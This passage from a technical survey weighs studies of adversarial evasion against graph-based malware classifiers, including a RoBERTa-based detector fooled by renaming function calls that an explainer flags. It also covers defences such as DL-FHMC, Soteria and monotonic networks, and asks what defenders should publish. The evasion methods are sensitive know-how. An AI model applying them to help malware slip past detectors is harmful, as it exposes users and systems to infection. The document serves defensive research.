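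GEA results support the same conclusion. Joining a complete 59-node Tsunami program to programs from other classes changed about 64% of the labels on both networks, but neither network ever assigned the label "Tsunami". The combined graph contains a complete Tsunami program, but its statistics describe a mixture of two programs. Only the largest Mirai program, with 274 nodes, gave a strong result. Joining it to other programs produced the label "Mirai" 93% of the time on the first network and 54% on the second. An addition of that size dominates the statistics of most programs in the collection.

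Gafgyt patterns also affected the two networks very differently, causing one to misclassify 3% of benign programs as Gafgyt and the other 46%. CORK's patterns do not depend on a classifier, and both networks were trained on the same programs and the same 23 statistics, so the difference must come from what each network learned. A pattern can therefore separate two classes in the data very well without being what a given classifier recognises.

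The follow-up paper suggests why attacks reached the label "benign" so much more easily than that of any family. Benign programs are diverse, while members of a malware family closely resemble each other. A classifier can therefore learn a narrow range of statistics for each family and treat most other programs as benign. Almost any change then pushes a malware sample out of its family's range, but few changes push a program into another family's. The 2021 evaluation supports part of this explanation, suggesting that many near-identical versions of the same malware may lead classifiers to learn exact matches.

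This limits what the 100% can show about the benign patterns. If "benign" is the default answer, these small patterns may have worked because they changed the numbers, not because they looked benign.

A pattern may still matter to the classifier even if a targeted attack that adds it fails. The network might need the pattern together with other features of the family, just as the invented classifier in the earlier sections needed both the decoding loop and the sending code. The failed attack does show that adding the pattern is not enough.

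### Changing what an explainer marks

Wheeler, Aryal and Gupta (2026), in *Explainability-Guided Adversarial Attacks on Transformer-Based Malware Detectors using Control Flow Graphs*, used explanations of a classifier's decisions to guide their attack. Their detector is built on RoBERTa, a language model that uses the transformer, the neural network design behind most modern language models. They extracted a graph of the calls between a program's functions, turned it into a text sequence of function names, and gave the model 16 calls per program. The paper calls this graph a control flow graph, although its nodes are functions.

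They trained the detector on two datasets. It reached 95.35% accuracy on the small one, which had 6,679 malicious and 2,900 benign Windows programs, and 94.69% on the large one, which had 94,123 malicious and 54,154 benign.

Integrated Gradients then scored how much each function name contributed to the "malicious" classification. The attack replaced the names that had positive scores with invented ones. It repeated both steps until the detector classified the program as benign or the attack reached a fixed number of rounds. The team attacked 2,500 malicious programs per run and averaged three runs for each setting. Some programs had no function name with a positive score, so the attack had nothing to change. The table gives the success rate with and without these programs.

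| Maximum rounds | Small dataset, all programs | Small dataset, changeable programs only | Large dataset, all programs | Large dataset, changeable programs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.7% | 97.2% | 61.5% | 85.4% |
| 2 | 88.5% | 93.8% | 65.5% | 95.3% |
| 3 | 91.4% | 99.4% | 69.9% | 97.0% |
| 5 | 90.8% | 99.7% | 67.4% | 88.2% |

The paper's conclusion gives a 94% success rate for the large dataset. That figure matches only the last column, which excludes 24% to 31% of the programs. The detector still caught those programs, so the relevant range for judging the threat is 62% to 70%.

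On the large dataset, attacks with five rounds succeeded less often than attacks with three. The drop must come from differences between runs, because a later round takes place only if the earlier ones have failed, so extra rounds cannot reduce the number of successes on the same detector and programs. These differences were large, and some runs on this dataset succeeded only about 53% of the time. Wheeler and colleagues instead suggest that further changes may start to work against the attacker.

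For the programs that the attack could not change, the explainer found no function name that counted towards the detector's "malicious" verdict. Wheeler and colleagues think that parts of some names had positive scores, which disappeared when they added up the parts of each name. Another possibility is that the detector already leans towards "malicious" on the blank input from which Integrated Gradients starts, so a program can keep that label without any positive evidence. For more than a quarter of the malware in the large dataset, the explanation contained nothing that an analyst could read as a reason for the verdict.

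Wheeler and colleagues made assumptions that favour the attacker even more than those in SGEA. They assumed that the attacker has full access to the model, including its gradients and training data. According to their published algorithm, the attacked programs came from the training set. They altered the sequence of names that the model reads, but did not build a working program to match. They argue that such a program is possible in principle and fairly simple to make with the source code, but acknowledge that it could break if many functions were affected.

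The detector's narrow input may also have helped. Sixteen calls are a small part of most programs, and many may be routine. The most frequent names in the small dataset were the program's entry point and standard Windows start-up functions, which benign and malicious programs share. Another frequent name, which appeared 1,781 times, was the memory address of an unidentified function. Wheeler and colleagues suggest that it may come from how a compiler generates code or from many samples of the same family. These counts do not show which names the detector relied on, but a model that reads mostly start-up code gets little information about what a program does later.

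An attack of this kind closely resembles the necessity test for explanations, so a success rate of 62% to 70% could be evidence that the explainer had found calls the detector relied on. But the invented names had never occurred in training, so the attacks, like tests on cut-down graphs, may have changed the detector's output because the input was unfamiliar.

### Would an unguided change have worked as well?

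The SGEA team did not test adding randomly chosen subgraphs of the same size, and Wheeler and colleagues did not test replacing the same number of randomly chosen calls. Without these comparisons, the studies can't show how much of the attacks' success came from the mined patterns or the explainer, and how much from detectors that almost any change would fool.

The 2021 evaluation by Abusnaina and colleagues gives reason to suspect the detectors. It covered 5,295 device programs and several kinds of input, including the same type of graph statistics. The team shifted each input number by a percentage of the largest value found for it. With shifts of 1% to 5%, all the classifiers except those that used byte frequencies did no better than guessing.

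These shifts can be large for small programs. If the largest program in a collection has 1,000 blocks, a 1% shift changes every program's block count by ten, including that of a program with only 43. The shifted values also may not match any real program. Still, no pattern or explanation guided the shifts. If classifiers on graph statistics are this unstable, SGEA may have needed little guidance to succeed.

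*Semantic-preserving Reinforcement Learning Attack Against Graph Neural Networks for Malware Detection* (2020) properly compared a related attack, which did not use explanations, with other attacks. It tested them on two graph neural networks that read control flow graphs and had accuracies of 93.92% and 95.77%. All the attacks added instructions that have no effect on the program, up to the same limit, but differed in how they chose what to add and where.

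| How the attack chose its changes | First network deceived | Second network deceived |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 45.6% | 72.3% |
| Using gradients from an imitation of the detector | 41.2% | 83.1% |
| Keeping random changes that helped | 97.3% | 96.7% |
| Learning from the detector's responses | 100% | 100% |

Random changes alone deceived one network almost half of the time and the other almost three quarters of the time, so guidance accounts for only part of the 100% success rate. Guidance from an imitation of the detector (second row) did slightly worse than random changes on one network and better on the other. Guidance helped most when it came from the detector's own responses.

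The best controlled evidence on explanations comes from a detector that does not use graphs. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Malware Analysis* (2024), a survey, describes work by Aryal and others on the raw-byte detector MalConv. They estimated Shapley values for the bytes of 6,000 Windows malware samples and found that changes in the regions with high values evaded detection significantly more often than random ones. An explainer can therefore help an attacker. How much it helps against a graph classifier is harder to tell from the published results, because the attacks often combine several techniques. For example, *FCGHUNTER* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports an average success rate of 87.9% in 40 tests on Android detectors that use function call graphs, but feedback from an interpretation method is only one component of its search.

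## Can defenders use the same patterns, and what should they keep private?

Adding code to a malware sample can change a classifier's answer, but any recognisable pieces of its family's control flow remain in the altered graph. The team behind SGEA, the attack that adds mined benign patterns to malware, used this fact to build a defence called DL-FHMC. *A Deep Learning-based Fine-grained Hierarchical Learning Approach for Robust Malware Classification* describes the system, which searches for malware patterns in every program that a first classifier has classified as benign.

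### Searching for the family's patterns

The first classifier is of the kind that SGEA had fooled, with the same 23 graph statistics as input. DL-FHMC adds a second check behind it:

1. Run gSpan on the training programs of each malware family (Gafgyt, Mirai and Tsunami) and collect the frequent subgraphs with 5 to 20 nodes.
2. Drop the patterns that occur in fewer than 5% of the family's programs or in more than ten benign training programs.
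3. Rank the rest by size, frequency in the family, rarity among benign programs, and coverage, which favours patterns from programs that contain few others. Keep the top 10,000 for each family.
4. When the first classifier calls a program benign, use VF2 to check its graph for each of the 30,000 patterns, and record the results as a row of ones and zeros.
5. Give this row to a second classifier, trained on such rows to separate malware from benign programs.
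6. Send the programs that it finds suspicious to an analyst, or run them in an isolated environment.

Mining took more than 160 hours and produced about 2.15 million candidates. More than 2 million came from Tsunami, the smallest family, with 210 training programs. Many of these candidates may be parts of the same few stretches of shared code. Unlike CORK, DL-FHMC ranks each pattern separately, so near-copies may fill most of the 10,000 places for Tsunami. The filter is also loose for a family this small. A pattern can pass if 11 Tsunami programs and 10 benign ones contain it, although there were over ten times as many benign programs.

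In the 2020 tests, the second check caught 88.5% of the altered malware that had fooled the first classifier and wrongly flagged 7% of benign programs. It caught 79.6% of the samples made with mined patterns. A year later the team repeated the work on a larger collection of 10,091 programs and got different results. In *DL-FHMC*, Abusnaina, Abuhamad and colleagues (2021) report that neural networks were not effective as the second classifier and recommend a random forest. The table shows how much of the altered malware each version caught.

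| Added to the malware | Neural network, 2020 (7% false alarms) | Neural network, 2021 (5% false alarms) | Random forest, 2021 (5% false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest benign program | 62.8% | 62.7% | 86.8% |
| Median-sized benign program | 98.8% | 55.0% | 82.5% |
| Largest benign program | 100% | 48.8% | 100% |
| Mined benign patterns | 79.6% | 57.2% | 81.9% |

The 100% figures are weaker evidence than they appear. The team suggested that a large addition is more likely to contain some of the 30,000 malware patterns by chance. If so, the added benign program is partly responsible for the alarm and might trigger it on its own. The team joined the same large program to every malware sample, so one program that happens to contain such patterns could account for the whole row. The mined patterns, with about seven nodes each, are a better test of whether DL-FHMC recognises the malware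 itself.

False alarms matter more than they appear to in the table, because altered malware is probably rare among the programs that reach the second check. Suppose 10,000 benign programs and 100 altered malware samples arrive. At a 5% false alarm rate, the random forest would flag 500 benign programs and 82 malware samples. At a 1% rate, it caught 74.3% of the samples made with mined patterns, so it would flag 100 benign programs and 74 malware samples. The 1% setting looks more practical, because someone has to analyse every flagged program, and Bilot and colleagues describe running programs for analysis as very resource-intensive.

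Matching is also slow, taking from several minutes to several hours to check one program for all 30,000 patterns. Abusnaina and colleagues suggest checking only the programs that the first classifier calls benign with low confidence, but this would let through any altered program that the classifier calls benign with high confidence.

### Can malware lose its family's patterns?

The team argues that an attacker can defeat DL-FHMC only by hiding the malware patterns, and that hiding them means changing the malicious code's control flow, which damages its function. The evidence for these two claims differs.

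The claim that additions cannot hide a pattern is sound, because new blocks and arrows leave the old ones in place. An addition can turn a zero in the row into a one but never a one into a zero. Yet DL-FHMC still missed about a fifth of the samples made with mined patterns. Some of these programs may never have contained enough of the 30,000 patterns. In other cases the added patterns may have lowered the score, since the second classifier could have learned to treat certain patterns as signs of a benign program. The published tests cover benign programs and altered malware but not unaltered malware, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

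The claim that changing the control flow must damage the program's function is much weaker. A compiler can turn the same source code into quite different graphs, as the adding program in the first section showed. The patterns record only the shape of the control flow, not the instructions. About 15% of benign programs contain at least one of them, and Abusnaina and colleagues acknowledge that in most cases this doesn't indicate malicious code. There is little reason to assume that a malicious function requires a particular shape if that shape can also occur without it.

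*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) reports that attackers have turned to control flow graphs now that defences against changes to raw bytes have matured. It describes MalGuise, a system that searches for ways to change the control flow of Windows malware without changing what the malware does. MalGuise has not been tested against DL-FHMC, but its success against other detectors shows that programs that do the same thing can have different control flow.

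Abusnaina and colleagues acknowledge that DL-FHMC would have to unpack a packed program before searching it for the family's patterns. They also say that the pattern list needs continuous updating to cover new variants.

The tests also lacked an attacker who knew about the second check. The altered samples were made to fool the first classifier, and DL-FHMC then examined the ones that succeeded. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) tested other malware defences, first against attackers who did not know about a defence's separate detector for altered samples, and then against attackers who did. PAD-SMA held up well against the unaware attackers. AT-MaxMA was among the strongest against informed attackers, but attacks on it still succeeded 23% of the time with up to 10 changes and 65% with up to 50. The 79.6% and 81.9% for DL-FHMC are therefore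 best read as results against an attacker who isn't trying to avoid it.

### Looking for graphs that seem altered

A defender can also ignore malware patterns and look for signs that someone has tampered with a graph. In 2020, Alasmary, Abusnaina and colleagues, in *Soteria*, presented a system that does this for the same three families of device malware. It learns what unaltered graphs look like and sets aside those that don't fit:

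1. Number the blocks of the control flow graph in two ways, by how many connections each block has and by its distance from the program's entry.
2. Walk through the graph at random, ten times for each numbering, and write down the numbers of the blocks visited.
3. Count short runs of numbers in these walks. The walk 7, 3, 4, 1, for example, contains the pairs 7–3, 3–4 and 4–1.
4. Give the counts to an autoencoder, a neural network trained to reproduce its own input. Because it has seen only unaltered programs, it should reproduce unfamiliar input badly.
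5. Set the program aside if the error is too large. Otherwise, pass it to a classifier that names the family or calls it benign.

Adding code can change the numbers Soteria assigns to many existing blocks, so a local change shows up throughout the walks. The walks also differ each time, so an attacker who knows Soteria's design still cannot know which features it will compute.

Soteria detected 97.79% of 30,078 altered graphs. It also wrongly flagged 6.16% of the unaltered test programs. All the wrongly flagged programs were Gafgyt malware, but the test included only 600 benign programs, so the true false-alarm rate for benign programs could still be as high as about 0.5%.

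The average includes many altered graphs that matter less to a defender, such as benign programs with malware added or one malware family joined to another. The case that matters most is malware joined to a benign program. When that program was the largest benign one, Soteria caught 85.34% of the samples and called most of the rest benign, so about one in ten got through. Large additions are the hardest case for Soteria, probably because a big enough benign program makes the whole graph look like an ordinary benign one. DL-FHMC's random forest caught all of them.

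Soteria's results depend heavily on its error threshold, which was the average error on the training programs plus one standard deviation. With the average alone, Soteria caught every altered graph but also set aside more than 60% of unaltered programs. With the average plus two standard deviations, it set aside nothing. The training programs came from projects on GitHub, and benign software that differs from them could have errors above the threshold.

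Alasmary and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the system's design, but the attack they tested, GEA, does not use that knowledge. They did not test SGEA's smaller mined patterns. They also acknowledge that rewriting code in an equivalent form can change its control flow graph, which contradicts the argument used to defend DL-FHMC, although several people worked on both systems.

### Scores that additions cannot lower

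Both systems rely on a classifier that additions might still push towards "benign". *MAL2GCN* (Kargarnovin, Sadeghzadeh and Jalili, 2022) removed this possibility for one kind of addition. Its graph neural network takes a Windows program's function call graph as input, with each function described by how often it uses 500 chosen library functions and 500 chosen pieces of text.

In an ordinary network, some of these counts lower the malware score. Suppose a call that inserts code into another program adds 3 to the score, each call that prints a document subtracts 1, and the network flags programs that score at least 1. A malware sample with one insertion call scores 3, but adding four printing calls lowers its score to −1, so it is not flagged. Kargarnovin and colleagues set every negative weight to zero after each round of training. Printing calls then cannot lower the score, so the sample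 still scores at least 3.

The argument extends to the whole network because raising any layer's inputs never lowers its outputs. Counts and weights cannot be negative, and the functions between layers never fall when their input rises. If the network already detects a piece of malware, adding library calls or text to the malware's existing functions cannot change the verdict.

The restriction lowers accuracy slightly because nothing in a program can count in its favour. For example, a legitimate debugging tool's ordinary behaviour cannot offset the fact that it inserts code into other programs. On 9,590 test programs, accuracy fell from 97.44% to 96.41%, while the share of malware that the network missed rose by more, from 2.84% to 4.88%. Classification remains fast, at about a third of a second per program, including graph extraction.

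The robustness test used 2,000 altered versions of one program, a tool that criminals use to disguise malware. The network with non-negative weights detected all of them, compared with 40.05% for the ordinary network and 75.20% for one also trained on altered samples. Because all 2,000 versions came from one program, this result mainly confirms the proof, which already covers additions inside the program's functions once the network recognises the original. The proof does not help with the 4.88% of malware that the network misses from the start.

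The guarantee also does not cover additions that change which functions the graph contains, because Mal2GCN averages over a program's functions and that average can fall when the set of functions changes. Kargarnovin and colleagues list other limits common to all static analysis: packed programs, libraries that load only at run time, and text that stays encrypted until the program needs it.

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, avoid averages. Their detector, MalSets, reads an Android app as a set of features, such as permissions and function calls, without a graph. It turns each feature into a list of numbers and keeps the largest value in each position. If an app's two features are (0.9, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.4), the result is (0.9, 0.4). Adding a benign feature (0.3, 0.6) gives (0.9, 0.6), and no number has fallen. Averaging would have lowered the first number from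 0.5 to 0.43. A final layer with non-negative weights then ensures that

$$f(S \cup o) \ge f(S)$$

where $S$ is the app's set of features, $o$ is whatever the attacker adds, and $f$ is the malware score.

Herzog and colleagues trained MalSets on apps from 2021, updated it every month, and tested it on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. None of the five kinds of attacker they tested, including one with full access to the model, got a malicious app past MalSets by adding up to 100 fragments of benign code to it. Making earlier detectors resist such additions had reduced their performance, in one case lowering the detection rate by about 13%, but MalSets matched the best ordinary detectors on unaltered apps. Herzog and colleagues treat removing or disguising features as outside their scope, although they note that both are feasible.

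Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, explain how far the idea can go. They call a detector robust if no change available to the attacker turns a "malicious" verdict into a "benign" one. Written out, for every program $P$ and every version $P'$ that the attacker can make from it,

$$f(\phi(P)) \ge \tau \;\Rightarrow\; f(\phi(P')) \ge \tau$$

Here $\phi$ turns a program into features, $f$ is the malware score and $\tau$ is the threshold for an alarm. A detector meets this condition if the attacker can only increase its features and its score never falls when those features increase. Gimenez and colleagues also prove that any robust detector is equivalent to one of this form, given the right features.

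The hard part is finding those features. Suppose an attacker replaces one Windows function for opening files with an equivalent one. The count for the original function falls, but the combined count for both stays the same, which makes it a better feature. Gimenez and colleagues train a network to find such combinations from examples of attacks. It can only learn from the attacks in its training data, and even their stronger guarantee assumes that the defender keeps an accurate picture of what attackers can do.

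DL-FHMC meets half of this condition. Its features record whether each pattern is present, so additions can only raise them, but the second classifier's score can still fall when they rise. Neither half holds once an attacker can rewrite the code.

### What each attack needed

Whether secrecy protects a detector depends on what an attacker has to know. The attacks on graph detectors from the previous section made quite different demands:

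| Attack | Data | Access to the detector |
|---|---|---|
| GEA (adds a whole benign program) | One benign program | None while making the change |
| SGEA (adds mined patterns) | Labelled programs, the same ones used in training | Its answer after each attempt |
| Wheeler and colleagues (changes what an explainer marks) | The training data | Full access, including gradients |

All three are also easier to carry out with the malware's source code, which malware authors usually have and researchers often lack.

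Keeping a model private does not protect it against GEA. Hiding the training data may help against SGEA, but perhaps not much, because an attacker could collect similar programs and mine them for patterns. The malware in the SGEA and DL-FHMC collections came from sources open to outsiders, and the benign programs came from GitHub. The studies did not test how well patterns from a separate collection would work.

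Hiding the model's design also may not protect the detector. *IoT-based Android Malware Detection Using Graph Neural Network With Adversarial Defense* (2025) describes attackers who knew what kind of graph the detector took as input and trained a substitute detector. Even when the substitute had a different design, the attack reduced the detection rate by 24% on one dataset and by 81.83% on another.

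The detector's answers seem more valuable to an attacker. In the 2020 comparison described in the previous section, attacks guided by those answers did better on both networks than attacks guided by an imitation of the detector. The operator of a public detector cannot hide its verdicts, but can withhold exact scores and limit repeated submissions of slightly different files.

### What to release, and to whom

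Defenders expose different information when they release patterns, explanations or models. A list of malware patterns, such as the 30,000 from DL-FHMC, shows which subgraphs the defender looks for and saves an attacker the 160 hours of mining. A list of benign patterns shows what an attacker might imitate, although the low success rates for individual families suggest that the patterns are often a poor guide to what a classifier has learned.

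Explanations reveal more about the model. Wheeler and colleagues needed gradients to find out which function names counted towards "malicious". A public service that explained its verdict on any uploaded file would reveal some of the same information without the gradients. A published report that explains the verdict on one old sample reveals far less, because the attacker cannot choose which file is explained. Releasing the model itself reveals the most, since an attacker can then test as many altered programs as they like in private.

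Defenders also have good reasons to release patterns. Analysts can only correct the ones they can see. Someone has to examine the shapes that turn up in 15% of benign programs to find out whether they are, for example, compiler code, and a secret list would keep causing the same false alarms. Sharing would also help with the constant updating that Abusnaina and colleagues call for, because one team may meet a new variant before the others. The Android signatures that Feng and colleagues mined are the easiest kind to share, because an analyst can read them and say what is wrong.

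The strongest argument for publishing a detector's design is that outsiders can test it. An earlier team gave MalConv, the raw-byte detector, non-negative weights to guarantee that attackers could not evade it by adding content to a file. Other researchers then evaded it that way. Kargarnovin and colleagues traced the failure to the layer that turns bytes into numbers, which breaks the guarantee even when its own weights are non-negative. In their test, this version of MalConv detected 0.08% of the altered samples, fewer than the ordinary version. If the design had stayed private, its owners might have kept trusting the guarantee.

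Testing doesn't require making everything public. Herzog and colleagues used a bank of 33,280 benign code fragments from earlier attack research, which its creators supply on request. They measured robustness using stored records of how each fragment changes an app's features, so they didn't have to build thousands of working malware samples. Defenders could likewise share pattern lists with analysts and researchers on request.

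Publishing a defence does little harm if it holds against an attacker with the full model, as MalSets does for additions. Soteria depends on random features that the attacker cannot predict, so its random choices must stay private even if the design is public. DL-FHMC is harder to judge because nobody has measured how much it weakens when the attacker has its list. Until someone does, its owners have reason to share the list only with people who can check it, and to assume that a determined attacker could mine something similar.
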